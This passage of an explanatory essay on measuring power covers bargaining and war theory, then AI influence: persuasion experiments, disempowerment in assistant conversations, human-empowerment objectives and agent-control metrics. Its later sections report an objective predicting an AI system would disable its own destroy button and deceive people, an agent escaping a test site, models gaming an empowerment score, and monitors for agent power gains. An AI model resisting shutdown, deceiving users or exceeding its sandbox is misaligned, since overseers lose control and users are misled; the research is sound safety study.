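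Wiese concludes that claims about power over someone always involve a value judgement. If we choose a reference price, we have already judged what is fair. If we use the neutral comparison, the imbalance shows up in what people do, such as paying high prices or playing someone else's game, rather than in the payoffs. We then have to judge whether that is unfair.

But the neutral comparison gives equality only if the price has already adjusted to the seller's strong position. Suppose custom fixes the price at 1/2 and each buyer has an equal chance of getting the glove. A buyer's expected gain is then 1/8, and he would lose all of it if the seller left. The seller would lose nothing if one buyer left, because she could still sell to another at the same price. So the comparison reveals her power over him when she charges what many people would call a fair price. Wiese acknowledges that methods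 other than the Shapley value may give less clear results.

### Paying for the right to decide

Even if the parties agree to measure power as Armstrong did, by the value of access to each other's decisions, they still have to decide how to compare the two values. Ana's help with the tax return was worth 6 to Ben and his repair was worth 3 to her, but these numbers are on separate scales.

Measuring each person's benefit in money doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Ben would pay at most £60 for the tax return, while Ana, who earns far more, would pay £90 for the repair. In money, Ben's help is worth more. But if £60 is a week's food for him and £90 is an evening out for her, he could fairly say that he depends on her more than she depends on him. The MWBS avoids the comparison by counting full control of the other player as 1 for both. This is a convention that someone could reject without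 overlooking any fact.

People may also value making decisions themselves, apart from what those decisions earn them. In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) tested this by pairing a principal with an agent and having each pair choose one of several projects. One project was best for the principal and another was best for the agent, but neither knew at first what the projects would pay. Each could spend effort to raise the chance of finding out. The principal started with the right to choose the project and could give that right to the agent before either spent any effort.

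Principals often kept the right to decide when they would have earned more by giving it up. Those who had the right also put in more effort than was profitable, while many of those without it would have earned more by putting in more effort. These mistakes compound, because a principal who won't delegate has to rely on an agent who has lost interest.

A principal might keep control because she dislikes risk or doubts that the agent will work hard, and neither would show that she values deciding for its own sake. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) accounted for these motives by comparing a principal's choices with her own valuations of the same risks. She first stated the lowest effort by the agent at which she would delegate, where she should be indifferent between delegating and keeping control. At that effort, each option amounts to a lottery with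 known prizes and probabilities. Later in the experiment, she put a price on both lotteries without any decision right attached.

For example, suppose a subject values the lottery she would face by keeping control at 50, and the one she would face by delegating at 58. If she was indifferent between keeping control and delegating, the right to decide must have been worth 8 to her. Her attitude to risk affects both values, so it can't explain the difference. Most subjects valued the right to decide in this sense.

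A right to decide often includes both freedom from interference and power over somebody else. Pikulina and Tergiman (2020) studied the second in *Preferences for Power*, using a game in which people could accept a lower payoff to determine what another person would get. They varied the fee between rounds to estimate what people would pay, over a range from $0 to $16.30. In each pair, chance determined whose decision counted, and the players never found out, so nobody could use the power to impress the other person. A substantial fraction of the subjects still paid for it. They valued it more when they determined the other person's payoff directly, and its value also depended on how much discretion they had.

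In *Who Wants Power?*, Gomez-Martinez and Herz looked for the same taste in general-population samples from six countries. Participants could divide money between two other people. The experimenters first found a set of divisions that each participant considered equally good, then measured how much she would pay to choose from that set herself rather than let somebody else choose. A person who cared only about the results would pay nothing. The experimenters found a taste for power in all six countries, though its strength varied a lot between individuals.

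Bargainers can easily misunderstand each other when one of them dislikes being bound by a promise. When Ana promises to do the tax return, she loses 2 from the work. If being bound by the promise makes her lose another 1.5, her total loss is 3.5, which is more than the 3 that control of Ben is worth to her, so under the MWBS she would not help. Ben sees only an afternoon of paperwork, so he may think she is holding out for better terms. He has some reason to suspect this, since bargainers can gain by exaggerating their losses under this rule. If he knew her real feelings, he would understand why she refuses, but he still would not know whether her dislike of being bound should get her better terms.

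### When both sides expect to win

Disagreements about facts do the most visible damage when both sides can fight. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states go to war at all. War is costly, so there should always be some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. In his model, states A and B dispute a territory of size 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and the war costs them c_A and c_B, measured by how much each of them values the territory. War is therefore a lottery with an entry fee:

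A's expected payoff from war = p − c_A

B's expected payoff from war = 1 − p − c_B

A prefers any share above p − c_A to fighting, and B would rather give A any share below p + c_B than fight. Both are therefore better off with any settlement between these two limits, which are c_A + c_B apart. For example, suppose two people can divide $100 if they agree, or pay $20 each to fight for all of it with equal chances of winning. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any division that gives each more than $30.

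This requires that the territory can be divided and that neither side enjoys gambling. Fearon thinks both assumptions are usually reasonable. When a prize such as a throne can't be split, states can add payments or concessions on other issues.

Now suppose the two states disagree about p. A thinks it would win with probability 0.7, B thinks A would win with probability only 0.4, and fighting would cost each of them 0.1. A demands at least 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 of the territory, while B offers at most 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. There is no settlement that both would accept. In general, if p_A and p_B are the two estimates of A's chance, a deal is possible only if

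p_A − p_B < c_A + c_B

Here the estimates differ by 0.3, and the two sides' losses from fighting add up to only 0.2. If each side's losses were 0.2 instead, A would settle for 0.5 and B would offer up to 0.6, so they could agree on a border without agreeing about who was stronger. The same disagreement is therefore more likely to lead to a fight when the losses from fighting are small.

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Fearon responds that this leaves unexplained how rational leaders can disagree. Under a strict view of rationality that he takes from Harsanyi, two people with the same information should reach the same probabilities. Military experts with the same information may still disagree because the world is complicated, but then at least one of them has failed to work something out. Fully rational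 leaders can disagree only if each knows something the other doesn't, such as the quality of its own troops or what an ally has promised. They could then share what they know, agree on p, the probability that one side would win, and find a settlement.

### Why the two sides don't compare notes

A state that wants a good settlement has an incentive to exaggerate its strength. Suppose A would demand less if B announced that it was ready to fight. B would then make that announcement even if it would never fight, so A would learn nothing from it and have no reason to demand less. A signal is informative only if a weaker or less determined state would be unwilling to send it. Mobilising troops can be informative because it is expensive and hard to reverse, but it also makes war more likely.

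In July 1914, Russia told Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders took little notice, because they knew Russia had an incentive to say this whether or not it meant to fight. The German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor, who did not want to look like the aggressor, pretended to go along with a British proposal for a conference. Britain may therefore have realised too late how strongly it needed to warn Germany.

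States can also have reasons to hide their strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side an even chance if it attacked immediately. The two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning added up to nearly 1.5. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. According to Fearon, Japan was willing to compromise, but Russia refused because it did not believe Japan would dare to attack.

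Japan could not simply have told the Russians that they were wrong. The Russians would not have believed a general claim about the quality of Japan's army. A detailed account of Japan's plans might have changed their estimate, but it would also have helped them prepare and so lowered Japan's real chance of winning. Sharing the information that could have settled the disagreement would therefore have changed the balance of power that the two sides disagreed about.

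### War without a disagreement about strength

Blainey's explanation also leaves out some wars, because states can agree on p and still fight. Suppose both know that A would win with probability 0.5, and that war would cost A 0.1. War would cost B either 0.1 or 0.4, and A thinks the two are equally likely. If A demands 0.6 of the territory, B will give way in either case. If A demands 0.9, B will give way only if its cost is 0.4. Otherwise they fight, which is worth 0.4 to A. The larger demand is worth (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65 on average, which is more than 0.6, so A makes it and accepts an even chance of war. Here A is uncertain about B's willingness to fight, which is also part of B's bargaining power. Harsanyi counted it too, by including the cost of carrying out a threat.

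Two states may fight even if they know everything about each other, because the balance of power is about to change. Suppose state A would win a war against state B with probability 0.4 this year and 0.8 in any later year. Holding the whole territory is worth 1 this year, and each year counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, so holding it forever is worth 10. A war costs B 1. If B fights now, it wins with probability 0.6, so its expected payoff is 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5.

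The best peace A can offer is to let B have everything this year. From next year, A will be strong enough to demand 0.9 of the territory, leaving B with 0.1 a year. Those later shares are worth 0.9 in total, so peace is worth only 1.9 to B. Both would be better off if A could promise to demand less later, but nobody can enforce such a promise. The peace B would have to accept is bad enough that B can prefer war even without expecting an attack. If the leaders of A and B argued about which state was stronger, one might be talking about this year and the other about the next.

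### Optimism and deadlines

The optimists in Fearon's model overestimate what they would get if talks failed. Negotiators may also overestimate how strong they will be if talks continue. Muhamet Yildiz's *Bargaining without a Common Prior* (2003) studies this second kind of optimism. In his model, two people try to divide a sum that is worth less the longer they wait. In each round one of them gets to make an offer, and power in the talks comes from this opportunity. The two disagree about how often each will have it, even though neither has private information.

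Two people who are each sure that they will make every future offer may argue until time runs out if little time is left. Suppose they are dividing a sum of 1 that loses a tenth of its value each round. Whoever makes the offer in the last round can claim everything, because the other gets nothing by refusing. With two rounds left, each therefore thinks that waiting is worth 0.9. Their claims add up to 1.8, which is more than the 1 available, so they wait. The same happens with any number of rounds up to seven.

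With eight rounds left, the last round is seven rounds away, and waiting for it is worth 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48 to each person. Their claims now add up to 0.96, so they can agree immediately. The person who makes the offer keeps 0.52 and the other accepts 0.48. With nine rounds left, each expects to get 0.52 in the next round, which is worth 0.47 today, so again there is enough for both. The same is true however many more rounds we add.

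Yildiz proved a general version of this result. If both people will remain optimistic enough for long enough, they agree at once. Each knows that the other will stay confident and concede little, so the right to make an offer is worth little, and optimism about getting it hardly affects what either demands. In the example, the approaching deadline makes their disagreement harmful. The result doesn't help Fearon's two states, because each can go to war immediately and expects to do well if it does.

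### Reading the same evidence from different sides

Blainey thought that mutual confidence before wars came from moods and patriotism rather than from secret information. These explanations are hard to tell apart in real conflicts because both sides have secrets. The same question arises in lawsuits. Fearon notes that economists first explained costly trials by the parties' different expectations about the verdict, and later traced those expectations to private information about the strength of each case. In a laboratory, experimenters can rule out private information by giving both sides the same documents.

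Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer did this in experiments published in 1993 and 1995. They used a real case from Texas in which an injured motorcyclist sued the driver of a car for $100,000. One person in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and both read the same evidence. Before negotiating, each privately guessed what a judge who had read the case would award, and earned a bonus for an accurate guess. If they failed to settle in half an hour, the judge's award applied and both paid legal costs.

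In the 1993 experiment, participants who played the motorcyclist guessed about $14,500 more on average than those who played the driver. They had no strategic reason to do so, because their guesses were private and they were paid for accuracy. Pairs whose guesses were further apart were also less likely to settle. This is consistent with Fearon's inequality, which says that a settlement requires the difference between the two predictions to be smaller than the combined costs of a trial.

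*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) varied when people learned their roles, to test whether the difference came from those roles or from the kind of people in each pair. When people knew their side before reading the evidence, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Everyone had the same facts and the same incentives in the negotiation, so the gap seems to come from reading the evidence as an interested party.

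This is a problem for the idea that rational people with the same information will agree. More evidence may not settle a dispute about power either, because each side can interpret it with the same bias. How people use the evidence can matter more than how much they have. In a later experiment, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff asked people to list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. Of these pairs, 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the pairs that made no list.

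## How can an AI system's influence over people and other agents be measured?

If a negotiator asks an AI assistant to list the weaknesses of her case and then settles for less than she first demanded, the assistant has influenced her, but she may still be better off than if she had gone to court. We need two quantities to describe her position. The assistant's *influence* is how much her choice changes when its advice changes, which is Dahl's measure with the assistant in the professor's place. Her *retained power* is how much the result changes when her own preferences change, if the assistant's way of advising her stays the same.

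Suppose a user has to choose between X and Y. She follows the assistant 60% of the time and otherwise picks what she wants. If she wants Y, she picks X with probability 0.6 when the assistant recommends X, and never when it recommends Y. If she wants X, the two probabilities are 1 and 0.4. The difference is 0.6 either way, so the assistant's influence is 0.6 whatever it recommends. Her retained power depends on how it chooses its recommendations:

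| The assistant recommends | Chance of X if she wants X | Chance of X if she wants Y | Influence | Retained power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always X | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| X or Y, by coin toss | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| What she wants | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| The opposite | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

Influence alone therefore doesn't show that the user has lost power. An assistant's influence can add to her power if she makes mistakes. Suppose she picks the option she really prefers only 80% of the time when she chooses alone. Her retained power is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the assistant finds that option 95% of the time, and she follows it 60% of the time and chooses alone otherwise, she gets the option she prefers 89% of the time. Her retained power rises to 0.89 − 0.11 = 0.78.

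A retained power of 1 can still be fragile. If the assistant's maker changed it to recommend X every time, the retained power of the user in the third row would drop to 0.4, even if her trust in the assistant stayed the same. So the maker can have a good deal of power over someone who is getting everything she wants.

### What would have happened with other advice?

Records of recommendations and choices aren't enough to estimate an assistant's influence. Suppose users follow its recommendation 60% of the time and choose without listening to it the other 40%, so its influence is 0.6. If it always recommends what they already want, they choose the recommended option every time, and an observer might conclude that its influence is 1. To find the true figure, someone has to vary the recommendation independently of what users want, for example by tossing a coin.

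*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of question about a game. A *prediction* is about what to expect after observing something. In the example, a user who has heard "X" is certain to choose X. An *intervention* sets the recommendation from outside. If half the users want X, a user chooses X with probability 0.8 when the recommendation is set to X and 0.2 when it is set to Y. The difference, 0.6, is the influence. A *counterfactual* is about what would have happened if a past case had gone differently. A user who heard "X" and chose X would have chosen X with probability 0.4 after hearing "Y". Counterfactuals need the strongest assumptions, because nobody can give the same person both pieces of advice at the same moment.

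Influence is harder to measure in games because players adapt. Users may follow the assistant only because they think it knows what they want. If they discover that a coin toss determines its advice, they may stop listening, which would reduce its influence to 0. Hammond and colleagues therefore include the players' decision rules as variables in the model, so that it can represent how the rules respond to a change in the game. If the game has several equilibria, one can check whether an effect occurs in all of them. Hammond and colleagues also show that their framework covers earlier causal models of blame, manipulation and social influence.

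*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, was an early attempt to train artificial agents with an extra reward for influencing each other. Each agent uses its own model of the other agents to predict how they would respond to the action it took and to each action it could have taken instead. The more the predicted response to the actual action differs from the average over the alternatives, the larger the reward. In games where private and common interests conflict, agents trained with this reward earned more collectively than strong baseline agents trained without it, which often failed to learn at all.

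The method needs no outside experimenter, but its accuracy depends on the agent's model of the others. It also measures how much influence an agent has, not whether that influence helps. An agent could earn the same reward for a useful signal as for blocking another's path, so the collective gains may not carry over to games in which misleading others earns more reward.

### How persuasive is AI?

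With people, researchers can run the experiment directly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, randomly paired participants with an AI system or a human persuader, without saying which. Before and after a text conversation, the participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unpolitical. Several groups of humans competed, some for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The effects are in points on the 100-point scale:

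| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI beat the coached debaters even though they had practised against it and had seen what it would have written in their place. They caught up only when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to a debater's message length and writing speed, which cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The AI's lead therefore seems to come mostly from how much information it can deliver in a few minutes.

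In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by about 7 pence.

These are estimates of influence in one conversation between strangers. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of them re-rated the policies five to ten months after they had talked about them. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, no longer distinguishable from zero. A new donation decision, about four and a half months later, showed no detectable difference between AI and canvassers. So a single conversation has only a small lasting effect. But many people talk to AI systems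 every day, and the experiment did not test whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect.

### When the assistant changes what people want

Persuasion also makes retained power harder to define. Suppose 60% of the users who wanted Y want X after talking to an assistant, and everyone then chooses what they want. Measured by their later preferences, their retained power is 1. Measured by their earlier preferences, users who wanted X get it for certain, while users who wanted Y get X with probability 0.6. Their retained power is then only 0.4, the same as with the assistant that always recommends X.

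Neither date is right in every case. A user who changed her mind because she learned something true and relevant would not want her earlier preference to count. If the assistant misled her, the later preference seems suspect. Participants in a study by Hackenburg and colleagues were evidently poor at screening out false information. The number of claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and the share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. These results don't show which participants would change their minds back if they knew the truth.

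### Disempowerment in real conversations

An experiment can control what an AI system tries to do, but it can't show how people use AI outside a study. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values.

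In one example, a person is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince her that the forest is only scrubland, which would distort her beliefs. It could pressure her into a view of nature that isn't really her own. Or it could draft a public comment for her that doesn't express her position.

A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly rated the *potential* for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, if the assistant confirms a delusion about a government plot, the potential for distorted beliefs is severe. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common severe problem, occurring in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day if there were 100 million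 conversations a day. The severe forms of the other two each occurred in between 0.01% and 0.1% of conversations.

The rates varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software development, which made up roughly 40% of all use.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. They found users who had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and users who regretted or disowned their actions in 0.018%. Some people had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and then wrote that "it wasn't me". Most of those who had adopted a distorted belief still held it. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because many people never return to the same conversation to express regret.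 That is plausible, but false alarms also matter at such low rates, since a model that wrongly flagged one conversation in 5,000 would add 0.02 percentage points. More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but an error of one level can still make a moderate case look severe.

The study doesn't compare what users did with what they would have done without Claude. A man who sends a cruel message that Claude wrote might otherwise have sent a worse one of his own. The study also misses options that Claude never mentioned. If a user asks whether to leave her partner or put up with him, and Claude discusses only those two options, the transcript may not show that she would have preferred counselling.

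User satisfaction is a poor substitute for such a comparison. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. These conversations also became more common in the set between late 2024 and late 2025, but that doesn't show that the models became more disempowering, because the people leaving ratings may have changed too.

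### Measuring the power people keep

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) measures something closer to retained power. Heitzig and Potham want AI systems to protect people's ability to attain many possible goals, without having to know which goals people have. They measure a person's power as in the heating example, by log₂ of the sum of C^ζ over all possible goals, where C is the person's chance of attaining each goal.

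With ζ = 2, the user who follows the assistant 60% of the time has a power of 1 bit if it recommends what she wants. If it always recommends X, her chances are 1 for X and 0.4 for Y, so her power is log₂(1 + 0.16) = 0.21 bits. If it tosses a coin, her chance is 0.7 for either goal and her power is −0.03 bits. Retained power is 0.4 in both of the last two cases, but Heitzig and Potham's measure is higher when the assistant always recommends X, because she is then certain to get X if she wants it.

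To combine the power I of different people, they use

Combined power = −log₂ of the sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people

A larger ξ gives more weight to the people with the least power. Suppose two people can each choose between two goals, which gives each of them 1 bit of power. With ξ = 1, nothing the system gives one of them can make up for taking away the other's choice. With three people, however, the combined power increases if one loses her choice and each of the others can then choose among more than four goals. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gains to k others in the same position can outweigh the loss of a person's last binary choice if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person's choice against gains to nine others therefore requires a ξ of at least about 3.3.

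*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) tested an earlier version of the measure in a small simulated world with a robot and a human. A locked door kept the simulated human from a square it wanted to reach. The robot didn't know about that goal and treated every open square as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This shows that the idea can work in a tiny world with one human, whom the experimenters programmed. There is not yet a way to estimate the measure in large environments, and Heitzig and Potham call for tests with real people.

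Heitzig and Potham also derive how a system that pursued the measure would behave in some simple situations. If a person makes a mistake 10% of the time and is fairly patient, the system would ask her to confirm an order once before carrying it out. It would also limit the number of options it offers, because people make more mistakes with longer menus. The ideal number is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably a person picks the best option. For β = 3 and ζ = 2, this gives 19 options, but a person with β = 3 would pick the best of 19 only 53% of the time, compared with 95% of the time when choosing between two. Many people would find 19 options overwhelming, although Heitzig and Potham say that their system would not overwhelm people.

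A more worrying prediction is that, in most cases, the system would disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose the power they get from its help if it were destroyed. It might also deceive people about each other. Suppose Ana and Ben each expect the other to wait at the station, though both would rather meet at the café. The system could tell each of them that the other is on the way to the café. The lie would help them both, and their measured power would increase. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for creating false beliefs. They could also reduce people's dependence on the system by having it plan for a small chance that it will break down or turn against people.

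The measure can also miss options that an assistant hides, because someone has to list the possible goals. If a user has three attainable options and the assistant hides one, her power falls from log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits to 1 bit. But if the model never included the third option, her calculated power is 1 bit before and after, so the measure doesn't detect the loss.

### What can an AI agent control?

An AI system can also gain power without persuading anyone, for instance by getting access to an administrator's account. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) presents a way to measure this kind of control in programs that browse websites or use other software. Klyubin and colleagues defined empowerment as the most information an agent could send through its actions. Song and colleagues instead use the actions the agent actually takes, so options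 it never notices don't count towards its empowerment.

Song and colleagues train a neural network to recognise which later situation followed from the present one, both with and without the agent's action as input. The score is how much the action helps, and a higher score suggests that the agent has more control. If an agent always did the same thing in the same situation, its action would add no information and the score would be 0, however skilful the agent was. They therefore gave the agents many different tasks, so that their actions varied.

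In two simple puzzles where the right answer can be calculated, the estimates followed it closely, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. On copies of real websites, agents with higher scores tended to do better at their tasks in three of four areas. Scores and performance were unrelated in the fourth, online shopping, where comparing prices may have been harder than finding the right page.

Some high scores were misleading. One model left the test site in 40% of its runs on a copy of Reddit and browsed the real internet, which raised its score even though it failed its tasks. In a customer-service test, the smallest models scored highest because they made up invalid commands and got many different error messages. These messages depended on the models' actions but didn't help the models.

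The most direct test of power used a website where the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page to log in. When it could remember its previous step, OpenAI's GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. The estimate was 0.27 bits when agents typed valid login details and −0.09 bits when they typed invalid ones. The approximation can produce negative values even though the true value is never below zero. This suggests that a monitor could detect when an agent gains access to something important without a list of everything that might count as important.

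The agents in these tests used models that companies released in 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what the newest models can do. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that the measure leaves out indirect influence on the beliefs and decisions of other agents. An agent that persuades an administrator to change a setting may have as much power as one that logs in and changes it, but the method isn't designed to detect persuasion.

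### Who leads the research?

A simpler approach is to measure the share of an organisation's work that an AI system directs. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic noted that its own models had made the ratings.

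By June, Claude was already writing about 80% of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. But a programmer who types every line of a program may have no say in what it is for, so the share of work that Claude leads is a better guide to its influence. Even so, leading a share of the work doesn't give Claude the same share of the power, just as Ben's 49 votes out of 100 gave him no more power than Carol's one. The 26% that Claude leads could consist of routine projects that would have gone the same way under anyone, or it could include the few decisions that determine what the next model will be like.

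The count also doesn't show how much power the researchers retain. They may set the goals and be able to stop any project they dislike. The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario in which people keep control of the direction while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000. AI systems would then do about 99% of the work, but each person's decisions would have far larger effects than before.

Supervision can also become a formality. The Next Web reports that human code review is now what limits Anthropic's speed. If reviewers have too little time, they may approve work they would have rejected on a closer look, in which case their review has little effect on which work is accepted.

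Since Anthropic's models made the ratings, the figure may also reflect how they judge their own work, and they might give Claude too much or too little credit. If a newer model replaced the one that made the earlier ratings, part of the increase could come from the change of rater. To check the count's accuracy, people could review a random sample of projects without seeing the models' ratings. Measuring influence would take an experiment. Anthropic could randomly assign either Claude or a person to lead each of a set of similar projects, then compare the results. It could also change the researchers' instructions on some Claude-led projects and see how closely the work follows the new instructions.
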